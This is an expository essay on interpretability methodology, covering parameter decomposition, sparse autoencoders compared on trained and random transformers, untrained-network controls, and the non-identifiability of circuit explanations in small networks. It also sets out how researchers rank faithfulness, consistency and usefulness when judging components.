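*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the 100-input network probably doesn't pose the intended problem. Its designers wanted an example of computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic argued that the toy network could not show how SPD handles superposition. The critic added that the 100 inputs occupy 100 independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so they are easy to read off separately, and that SPD had left W_out, the interesting matrix, in one piece. A respondent, apparently one of the paper's researchers, conceded that the network was a weaker testbed than they had hoped but defended keeping W_out whole. They argued that giving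 each circuit its own output part would create a lot of noise, so a network that computes in superposition would mostly use W_out as one global map.

A newer toy model may allow a more conclusive test. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), researchers trained the model with a loss based on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors especially heavily. They then worked out by hand how it spreads each function over a sparse set of neurons. They propose this solution as a known answer for testing APD and SPD, but had not yet run those tests.

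When feature directions overlap, some weights carry out a circuit's logic and others are only side effects of the overlap, known as interference. Parameter decomposition is meant to separate the two, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested this on a network with a known interference component.

### Sixty-four circuits that look like eight

These toy models mostly have one planted mechanism per input, so they can't easily reveal when a decomposition merges several circuits into one part. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this problem for two unrelated circuits that share a rank-one part and are rarely needed at the same position. Splitting the part in two wouldn't make the decomposition sparser, because one of the halves would still be needed wherever the whole part was.

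The same argument works for larger groups. Suppose a matrix contains 64 circuits, each with its own read direction, and the network needs exactly one of them at each position. Suppose also that groups of eight share a write direction u. The circuits in a group add up to

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ + … + u v₈ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which is a single rank-one matrix. The weights are therefore a sum of 64 parts or of eight, and in both cases each position needs one part. If two circuits from the same group are ever needed together, a penalty on the number of important parts favours the eight.

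Eight may then be the right count for this matrix, but not necessarily for the network, because another matrix may group the circuits differently. For example, if the 64 circuits are arranged in an 8 × 8 grid, one matrix could merge the circuits in each row and another could merge those in each column. Each matrix would appear to contain eight parts, although each circuit uses its own combination of one part from each matrix.

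When one part merges eight circuits, removing it has the same effect on an input as removing the one circuit that the input needs. Merged parts also predict held-out outputs as well as separate parts do. A judge who read the activating passages might notice eight unrelated topics. Editing the part's write direction would also expose the merger, because it would change eight behaviours.

To discourage merging, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency. In simplified form, each use of a part costs

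1 + ½ log₂(1 + n)

where n is the number of positions in the batch at which the part is important. Their batches contain 32,768 positions. If all 64 circuits are equally common, a separate part is important at 512 positions and a merged part at 4,096. The cost per position is then 5.5 for separate parts and 7.0 for merged ones, so training should prefer to split them.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by the precision needed to store frequently used parts, but say they found it largely by trial and error. They also warn that weighting this penalty too lightly tends to produce fewer parts, each with several unrelated roles. Whether an analyst sees eight parts or 64 can therefore depend on the penalty, even though both sets add up to the same weights.

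### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

For networks that have learnt nothing, the best-known evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues trained them on several versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix;
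- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) left in place;
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time it appeared.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 sampled components. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the component. The score was the probability that the model ranked a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

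In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations roughly as well for random models as for trained ones. The random versions did worse in small models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

A network with random weights can still produce components that make sense. It receives the same vector whenever the word "cat" appears and usually preserves the difference between "cat" and other words, so an autoencoder can find a component that is active on "cat", and a judge can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers might make activations sparser than their inputs, but they leave the cause open.

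They did find that trained and random models had different kinds of components. For each component, they measured the entropy of its activation over tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and one bit if it falls equally on "cat" and "dog". In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if components became more abstract. In random models, it was mostly lower and didn't rise with depth.

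Other results do show differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in small models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because useful concepts in text are often rare words, which even a random network keeps distinct, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that stability across seeds collapsed on a random GPT-2, which suggests that the problem affects some measures more than others.

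Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may have been right, since a random network does keep "cat" apart from other words. It would still be a mistake to treat a good label as evidence that the network learnt something.

### Which tests an untrained network can pass

Together with earlier results, this gives a rough list.

| Test | Can an untrained network pass? |
|---|---|
| The decomposition is unique | Yes, with probability one for typical random weights |
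| Removing a component changes the output | Yes, as with any nonzero term of an exact sum |
| All components together predict new outputs | Yes, by algebra |
| Activations match an algorithm through an unrestricted mapping | Yes, as Sutter and colleagues showed |
| A judge can label the component | Often, for sparse autoencoders in large models |
| A few components reproduce the output | Usually not, unless the layer has few neurons |
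| The same components appear with a new autoencoder seed | Mostly not, in GPT-2 |

Whether a component recurs across networks depends on how researchers match components. Directions from two independent sets of random weights should match only by chance. But two random transformers could easily share a component for "cat" if researchers match components by the inputs that activate them.

A test that random networks can pass may still be useful if trained networks score much higher, so researchers need to report both scores.

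### A control for bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues made one such comparison for weights, plotting the eigenvalues of their negation feature next to those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation was about 0.004, the figure they give for typical interactions, and the matrix had 512 rows, the random eigenvalues would reach a magnitude of about 2 × 0.004 × √512 ≈ 0.18. The feature's two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are far larger in magnitude.

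This rules out independent random entries, but an untrained bilinear layer doesn't have independent entries in its interaction matrix. Each hidden neuron adds a matrix of rank at most two, so a layer with 512 inputs and ten neurons has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues whatever its weights. A fair control has to keep the architecture, and would compare the trained layer with several others:

- **Untrained:** the same layer at the start of training, with many different seeds.
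- **Redrawn:** random weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, as in Heap and colleagues' work, because training changes the size of weights.
- **Shuffled:** the trained weights, with the entries of each matrix in random order.
- **Re-paired:** the trained rows of W and V, with each row of V moved to a different neuron.

Shuffling has to break up the neurons, because reordering whole neurons, with the rows of W and V and the columns of P moved together, leaves the function unchanged and controls for nothing. Re-pairing is the most demanding control for judgements of meaning. A single neuron's eigenvectors lie along the sum and difference of its weight vectors, so if those vectors look like strokes, the eigenvectors may still look like strokes after re-pairing. The researcher should also run each control with both the trained embedding and a random one, since a trained embedding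 could make even a random direction look like part of a digit.

The four kinds of evidence then need small changes. An untrained digit classifier is already only about 10% accurate, so truncation can't lower its accuracy. The test should instead measure how closely the truncated layer reproduces the original layer's outputs. For recurrence, the researcher should compare pairs of untrained layers the same way as pairs of trained ones. The blinded digit-naming test should mix pictures from all the layers.

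The formula for how a mask raises an eigenvector's contribution holds for any weights, so masks should also push an untrained classifier towards a chosen output. If they work as well there as in a trained classifier, successful steering is not evidence that the eigenvectors are learnt features.

The comparison needs enough untrained layers that the trained one is unlikely to score highest by chance. If training made no difference to the score, a trained layer would still have a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 untrained ones. The researcher should choose the score before looking at the results, because with many possible scores the trained layer will probably come first on at least one by chance.

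### From toys to language models

Failure on a planted mechanism is more informative than success. If a method can't find five columns in a tiny matrix, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. But if it can, its success may still depend on conditions that language models don't meet.

How often a circuit is active is one such condition. Toy inputs are sparse, so their mechanisms are rarely active together, which makes them easy to separate. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' work worried that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active on many tokens. Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied that VPD can find a mechanism used at almost every position, but would struggle to separate many such mechanisms in one layer. In theory, they said, it should be able to separate circuits that are often but not always active,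 unless those circuits are always active together. They didn't know whether it could do so in practice.

Vigouroux and Sharkey asked their method for only three of the 100 mechanisms in the toy network, and it returned exactly those three. But they warn that language models sometimes have several mechanisms for the same job, so a decomposition could reproduce the behaviour with some of them and miss the others. They explored this redundancy in another toy model and consider the question far from settled.

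Even so, tests on planted mechanisms can correct researchers' expectations. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner studied how to group rank-one parts into larger mechanisms. He predicted that a measure based on output gradients would recover the known groups better than a simpler measure of which parts are important together, but the simpler measure did better. Without known groups to check against, researchers might have chosen the more sophisticated measure.

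A more realistic test would be to write a small circuit by hand into the weights of a trained language model, for example a circuit that predicts a made-up word after another made-up word. Analysts who didn't know about the circuit would then decompose the model and report what they found. Unlike fine-tuning the model for the same behaviour, writing the circuit by hand would determine the mechanism as well as the output, and the rest of the model would supply realistic interference. The circuit would probably still be tidier than a learnt one, so missing it would be strong evidence against a method, but finding it would be only modest evidence in the method's favour.

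## How the criteria disagree and how researchers rank them

A component can pass one kind of test and fail another, so the researcher has to decide which result to believe. The table gives an example of such a conflict for each pair of the four kinds of evidence.

| Pair | Conflict |
|---|---|
| Interventions and prediction | Bushnaq and colleagues' important components predict new text fairly well on their own, but a long search finds ruinous ways to remove the supposedly unimportant rest |
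| Interventions and recurrence | Indirect only: removing one VPD component had the effect its weights implied, while VPD components on average match poorly across seeds |
| Interventions and meaning | Pearce and colleagues' edge-pixel masks fooled a digit classifier without looking like digits |
| Prediction and recurrence | The most stable autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues compared were the least accurate |
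| Prediction and meaning | Paulo and Belrose's judges could make sense of many sparse autoencoder components, but activity predicted from labels mostly failed to replace the real activity |
| Recurrence and meaning | Heap and colleagues' judge could label components of random transformers, while Gerasimov and colleagues saw stability collapse in a random GPT-2 |

The three rows on recurrence all rely on decomposition stability, because hardly anyone has compared components across independently trained networks. The exception is the comparison of eigenvectors across digit classifiers, where the top eigenvectors did well on all four kinds of evidence. In the second and last rows, the two results also come from different components or different models, so testing the same components both ways might resolve those conflicts.

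### Why the tests disagree

Different tests often use different inputs, so they can disagree about the same component. Suppose a component matters on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2. An ablation test on those tokens would show a large effect. Averaged over ordinary text, the loss rises by only 0.00002, so a truncation test would discard the component.

Such a component would probably also score poorly on stability. In their position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched components between sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Components active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 to their match, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times per million. A low score for a rare component may only mean that the autoencoder saw too few examples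 of it.

Tests also disagree when a network determines a subspace but the analyst tests individual directions within it. For example, the eigenvectors of x₁² + x₂² can be any two perpendicular directions. One decomposition may return x₁ and x₂, and another the two diagonals, so the highest cosine similarity between their components is only 0.71. Removing both components has the same effect in either decomposition. But at the input (1, 1), removing x₁² lowers the output by 1, while removing ½(x₁ + x₂)² lowers it by 2. The similarity score and the single-component ablation therefore both reflect the analyst's arbitrary choice of directions. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues may be an example from a real model, since they agreed far better as wholes than component by component.

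Thresholds cause some of the conflicts too. A component whose output direction has a best match of 0.6 counts as matched under the cut-off of 0.5 that Bushnaq and colleagues used to test for splitting, but as unmatched under Paulo and Belrose's cut-off of 0.7. Interventions involve similar choices, such as what to replace the removed part with and how to score the damage. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices. It varies seven such choices together and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not survive changes that an analyst could reasonably defend.

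Finally, several decompositions may be equally good. Song and colleagues show how this can happen by training autoencoders with 160 components on an artificial dataset with 80 known features. The learned components matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. They explain that with twice as many components as needed, several can match one true feature well, and each run learns a different selection.

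Part of that gap arises because the comparison with the truth counts only the 80 best matches, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160 components, including the surplus ones. An analyst who saw only the 0.77 would underestimate how much of the truth each run had found.

### When every test agrees

Tests can also mislead when they agree. Suppose a network contains only the example neuron, which multiplies x₁ − x₂ by x₁ + x₂, and an analyst claims that x₁² is a feature. Earlier sections showed that each of the four kinds of evidence can support this claim, even though the network never squares x₁.

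The results of all four tests depend only on the function, so the claim passes them all for the same reason. Agreement is more convincing when a wrong component could have failed each test for a different reason. The four tests leave out changing a stored weight instead of a component. Setting the neuron's first weight on x₁ to zero gives −x₂(x₁ + x₂), which still depends on x₁. In a network with two squared neurons, setting the weight on x₁ to zero leaves only −x₂², so the squares predict the wrong result for the product neuron. In this tiny network, the analyst could also just read the weights.

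*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces several known failures of interpretability to non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence. It adds that the chance of finding a spurious explanation grows with the number and complexity of the candidate explanations. If one false component in 1,000 passes every test by luck, an analyst who screens 10,000 false components can expect about ten to pass.

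### Thousands of perfect explanations for one small network

How many explanations can pass a strict causal test? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for instance

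(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

An explanation has to state which gates the network uses and where it computes them. Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of looking for such an explanation.

The circuit-first search begins by finding where in the network the computation could happen. The researchers isolated every possible part of the network that connects inputs to output, ran each part alone, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to assign a logic gate to each neuron that was consistent with the neuron's activations.

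More than one logic gate can fit the same neuron. For example, a hypothetical neuron that computes a + b outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If the analyst counts 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts as "on", it computes AND. The activations are the same in both cases, but the choice affects which gates can fit in the next layer. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 across all circuits.

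The algorithm-first search begins with a formula and looks for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. It uses the causal test described earlier, and a mapping is perfect if the formula and the network give the same output after every pair of matching changes. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the network's 56 possible formulas by hand and found 159 perfect mappings, even after keeping only minimal ones. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the test could not identify which algorithm the network used or where it was.

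The researchers repeated the experiment on networks of different sizes and with other logic gates. Increasing the neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Under 2% of networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that contained 70% or more of the network.

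Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity causes much of the ambiguity, but training on more gates didn't come close to removing the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers are alarming, but they may be inflated. Many of the explanations presumably overlap heavily, and two that differ by one redundant connection count separately. The circuit-first search also removes everything outside the circuit at once, which is the weaker kind of ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues rejected it because parts that cancel each other out can pass it. Testing the 85 circuits with the rest of the network partly on would show how many still pass.

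The thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found also consist of neurons and logic gates, not rank-one pieces of weights. A unique decomposition would return only one answer, but researchers would still have to justify its form, and the discarded explanations would be arguments for other forms.

### Is a unique explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their own result. The least demanding is the pragmatic reply that if an explanation lets people predict and control the network's behaviour, it doesn't matter that other explanations would too. They point to the dispute over patching described earlier, in which Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied partly that their method's explanations could still be used to predict and control the model. On this reading, the two sides disagreed mainly about what an explanation is for.

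Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest candidate isn't enough, because more than one candidate could be the simplest in these experiments, and rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron would be odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring the explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also favour a proposal by Vilas and colleagues to test each explanation against many criteria. That would help only if an explanation can fail some criteria while passing others, which can't happen in the case of x₁².

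There may also be no criteria that can single out one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody considers mechanics unexplained as a result. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone can inspect a trained network's stored weights. There is a fact about whether the network has one product neuron or two squared ones, even if its outputs can't show which.

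Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may differ too much from language models for these results to carry over, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the problem disappears at scale. This seems right, given that the counts grew with size in the range they could test.

In response to the general finding that incompatible explanations can coexist, Song and colleagues point out that autoencoders can reach high agreement between runs. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a method could return the same explanation every time even when thousands of others fit equally well.

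### Faithfulness or consistency first

Bushnaq and colleagues rank mechanistic faithfulness above agreement between seeds because they suspect a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. When they judge a VPD decomposition, they look first at how little adversarial ablation changes the outputs and how few components each input needs.

This ranking puts first the property that matters most for understanding a network. In practice, though, using it means judging VPD by the quantities that VPD optimises, and VPD's robustness to longer searches is still poor. Low agreement between runs could therefore still mean that training got stuck, so it is a useful warning even for someone who ranks agreement second.

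Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency as a main criterion and report it routinely. They argue that

- nobody can replicate a finding about a component that disappears on the next run;
- labelling components is costly, and labels carry over only if the components do;
- outsiders can't check components learned from private data, so stability is one of the few signs of quality available to them;
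- steering, unlearning and similar applications already assume that a component is a well-defined thing.

These are good reasons to prefer stable components, but they don't show that the network uses those components. Principal component analysis returns the same directions on every run if its eigenvalues are distinct, so it would score a perfect 1 on consistency, as would the exact decompositions of bilinear layers. If consistency came first, these methods would rank highest whether or not the network used their components.

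Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data with as many components as true features, agreement between runs rose together with similarity to the true features. TopK autoencoders reached a similarity of about 0.97 to the true features, while standard ones reached 0.63. On real activations from Pythia 160M, the TopK autoencoders agreed with one another at about 0.80. That figure is a best case, because they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of autoencoder.

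They also offer a uniqueness theorem as an explanation. If every activation is a sum of at most k components, and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation, then a large enough dataset determines the components up to order and scale. But for a dictionary of d components, the theorem uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of d. The real autoencoders had 16,384 components and trained on 500 million tokens. Even with only two active components per token, the theorem would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, so it can't guarantee the 0.80.

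### Usefulness and intelligibility

Méloux and colleagues describe but do not adopt a pragmatic view, on which a component should be justified by its usefulness for prediction, control or decisions. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view, since they see sparse autoencoder components as a useful division of the activations. The view is attractive because a practical task gives a result from outside the decomposition. For example, it is hard to dismiss a component that helps engineers remove an unwanted behaviour more cleanly than a simple alternative does.

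A method that uses no components may be more useful than a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their model's emoticons by hand, but an adapter trained on enough examples did the job better. If usefulness were the only criterion, the adapter would rank higher, although it doesn't explain how the model handles emoticons. Usefulness also depends on the task, and a component that is good for editing may not help someone looking for hidden behaviour.

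Some researchers would not count an account as a mechanistic explanation just because it is useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to real entities in it, to trace causes step by step, and to be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which credits this definition to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, takes "falsifiable" to mean that the explanation yields testable predictions. Recurrence in other networks is not required. An explanation that does not refer to real entities may still provide useful rules of thumb. This requirement is the hardest to check, because rival decompositions of a neuron give different candidates for the real entities.

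Dooms and colleagues care more about which decomposition is interpretable than about which is true, but they also require it to reconstruct the activations competitively. In every layer they compared, unrestricted quadratic components had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by combinations of a few squared directions and then single squared directions. Most of the unrestricted components involved very many dimensions, whereas about five dimensions captured most of the combinations well. A strict accuracy requirement would therefore select components that are hard to picture, while a looser one would allow the combinations. By putting interpretability first, Dooms and colleagues also rank intelligibility to people above the network's own mechanism, which seems at odds with the χ-net paper's call to look for what matters to the model.

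### Matching the evidence to the claim

The rankings conflict partly because researchers want to establish different things. Song and colleagues themselves accept that components from a single run are good enough for exploration, but ask for measured stability when a claim concerns causes or safety. This can be extended to a general rule that the evidence a component needs depends on what someone claims about it.

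| Claim | Tests it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The network contains this component | Weights that match the stated form; repeated decomposition of the same network; untrained controls | A good label |
| It uses the component on these data | Interventions with a predicted, specific effect and matched controls; truncation tests on new inputs of the same kind | An exact fit with all terms present |
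| Other networks learn it too | Matches in networks trained independently, preferably on different data, compared with chance | New seeds for the decomposition alone |
| A person can understand it | Blinded judges; labels that predict activity on new inputs, including inactive ones | A few striking examples |

The rule resolves several of the conflicts above. The edge-pixel masks show that a classifier responds to certain patterns, whether or not anyone can recognise them. Similarly, a component that detects a backdoor does not need a match in clean networks, because nobody claims that clean networks learn it.

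It works less well for the claim that a network contains a component. That claim can be checked with algebra if it means only that the component is a term in a decomposition of the weights. But all four kinds of evidence can fail to settle the stronger claim that the component is a feature, as the x₁² example shows. Anyone making the stronger claim should therefore state the form of the decomposition and defend it separately, for example by showing that it matches how the architecture computes.

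Readers may also mistake a weak claim that researchers tested for a stronger one. "This component affects refusals on our test prompts" easily becomes "we found the model's refusal mechanism". This matters more when the claim goes to a regulator, the situation *Explanation Multiplicity* studies, because an official may act on the claim without seeing the choices behind it. So the rule is sound only if researchers write down the claim before the tests and don't strengthen it afterwards.

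### A hypothetical component

Consider a hypothetical component, H, from a VPD decomposition of a small language model. The following results are invented.

- **Ablation:** H is important on 0.5% of tokens. Removing it raises the loss there by 1.2 and elsewhere by less than 0.01. Removing other components of similar size and frequency raises the loss on H's tokens by at most 0.1.
- **Held-out prediction:** On new text, H's activity predicts which tokens its removal will harm, with a correlation of 0.8.
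- **Seed similarity:** When the researchers decompose the same model again, the closest match to H has a similarity of 0.3.
- **Label:** The best label is "various tokens in technical text", and judges find the intruder 35% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The first two results strongly support the claim that the model uses H on these data. An increase of 1.2 in the loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about 30% of what it was, which is unusual compared with the matched controls. The researchers would still want to repeat the ablation with other components partly off, in case H matters only because the rest of the model is intact.

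The similarity of 0.3 is harder to interpret. It is about average for a whole rank-one part in VPD, where chance is about 0.01. If the read and write directions match equally well, each has a cosine of about 0.55, which would be low for a sparse autoencoder. In Song and colleagues' comparison, about 83% of matched pairs scored above 0.58. A language model rated the similarity of the two labels at 8.3 out of 10 for those pairs, and at only 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. These ratings cover just 20 pairs per group, but they suggest that the second run's closest match to H might get quite a different label. H's rarity does not explain the low similarity well, because autoencoder components about as frequent as H had an average similarity of 0.89.

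So the claim that the model contains H as a distinct unit is unproven. Both runs decomposed the same language model, so they provide no evidence on whether other networks learn H. The claim that a person can understand H fails for now. But the judges' score is somewhat above chance, so H may mix a few things that make sense separately.

The most informative next test is to find out what the second decomposition has in place of H. Training a second language model would be expensive, and the researchers don't yet know what to look for in it. Asking for a better label would address only the last claim.

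The closest match may be poor because the second run has split H into several parts. If ten perpendicular parts each have a similarity of 0.3 to H, their best combination has a similarity of √(10 × 0.3²), or about 0.95. Ten parts that match only at chance level would reach about 0.04. The researchers should therefore try to rebuild H from a small group of parts, chosen by their weights alone. Subtracting the rebuilt H from the model would prove little, because anything so similar to H must have nearly the same effect. They should instead check when these parts are needed in the second run, and what happens on new text when they remove each whole part.

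If the parts matter mostly on H's tokens and usually together, both runs have found the same piece of the model, and only its division into parts is arbitrary. The researchers could then make their claim about the group and ask the judges to label the group. If the parts matter on separate subsets of H's tokens, H probably merges several mechanisms, which would also explain the vague label. If no small group can rebuild H, the two runs give different descriptions of the computation. The researchers should then test both descriptions with the same adversarial search and, if both survive equally well, report them as two candidate explanations.
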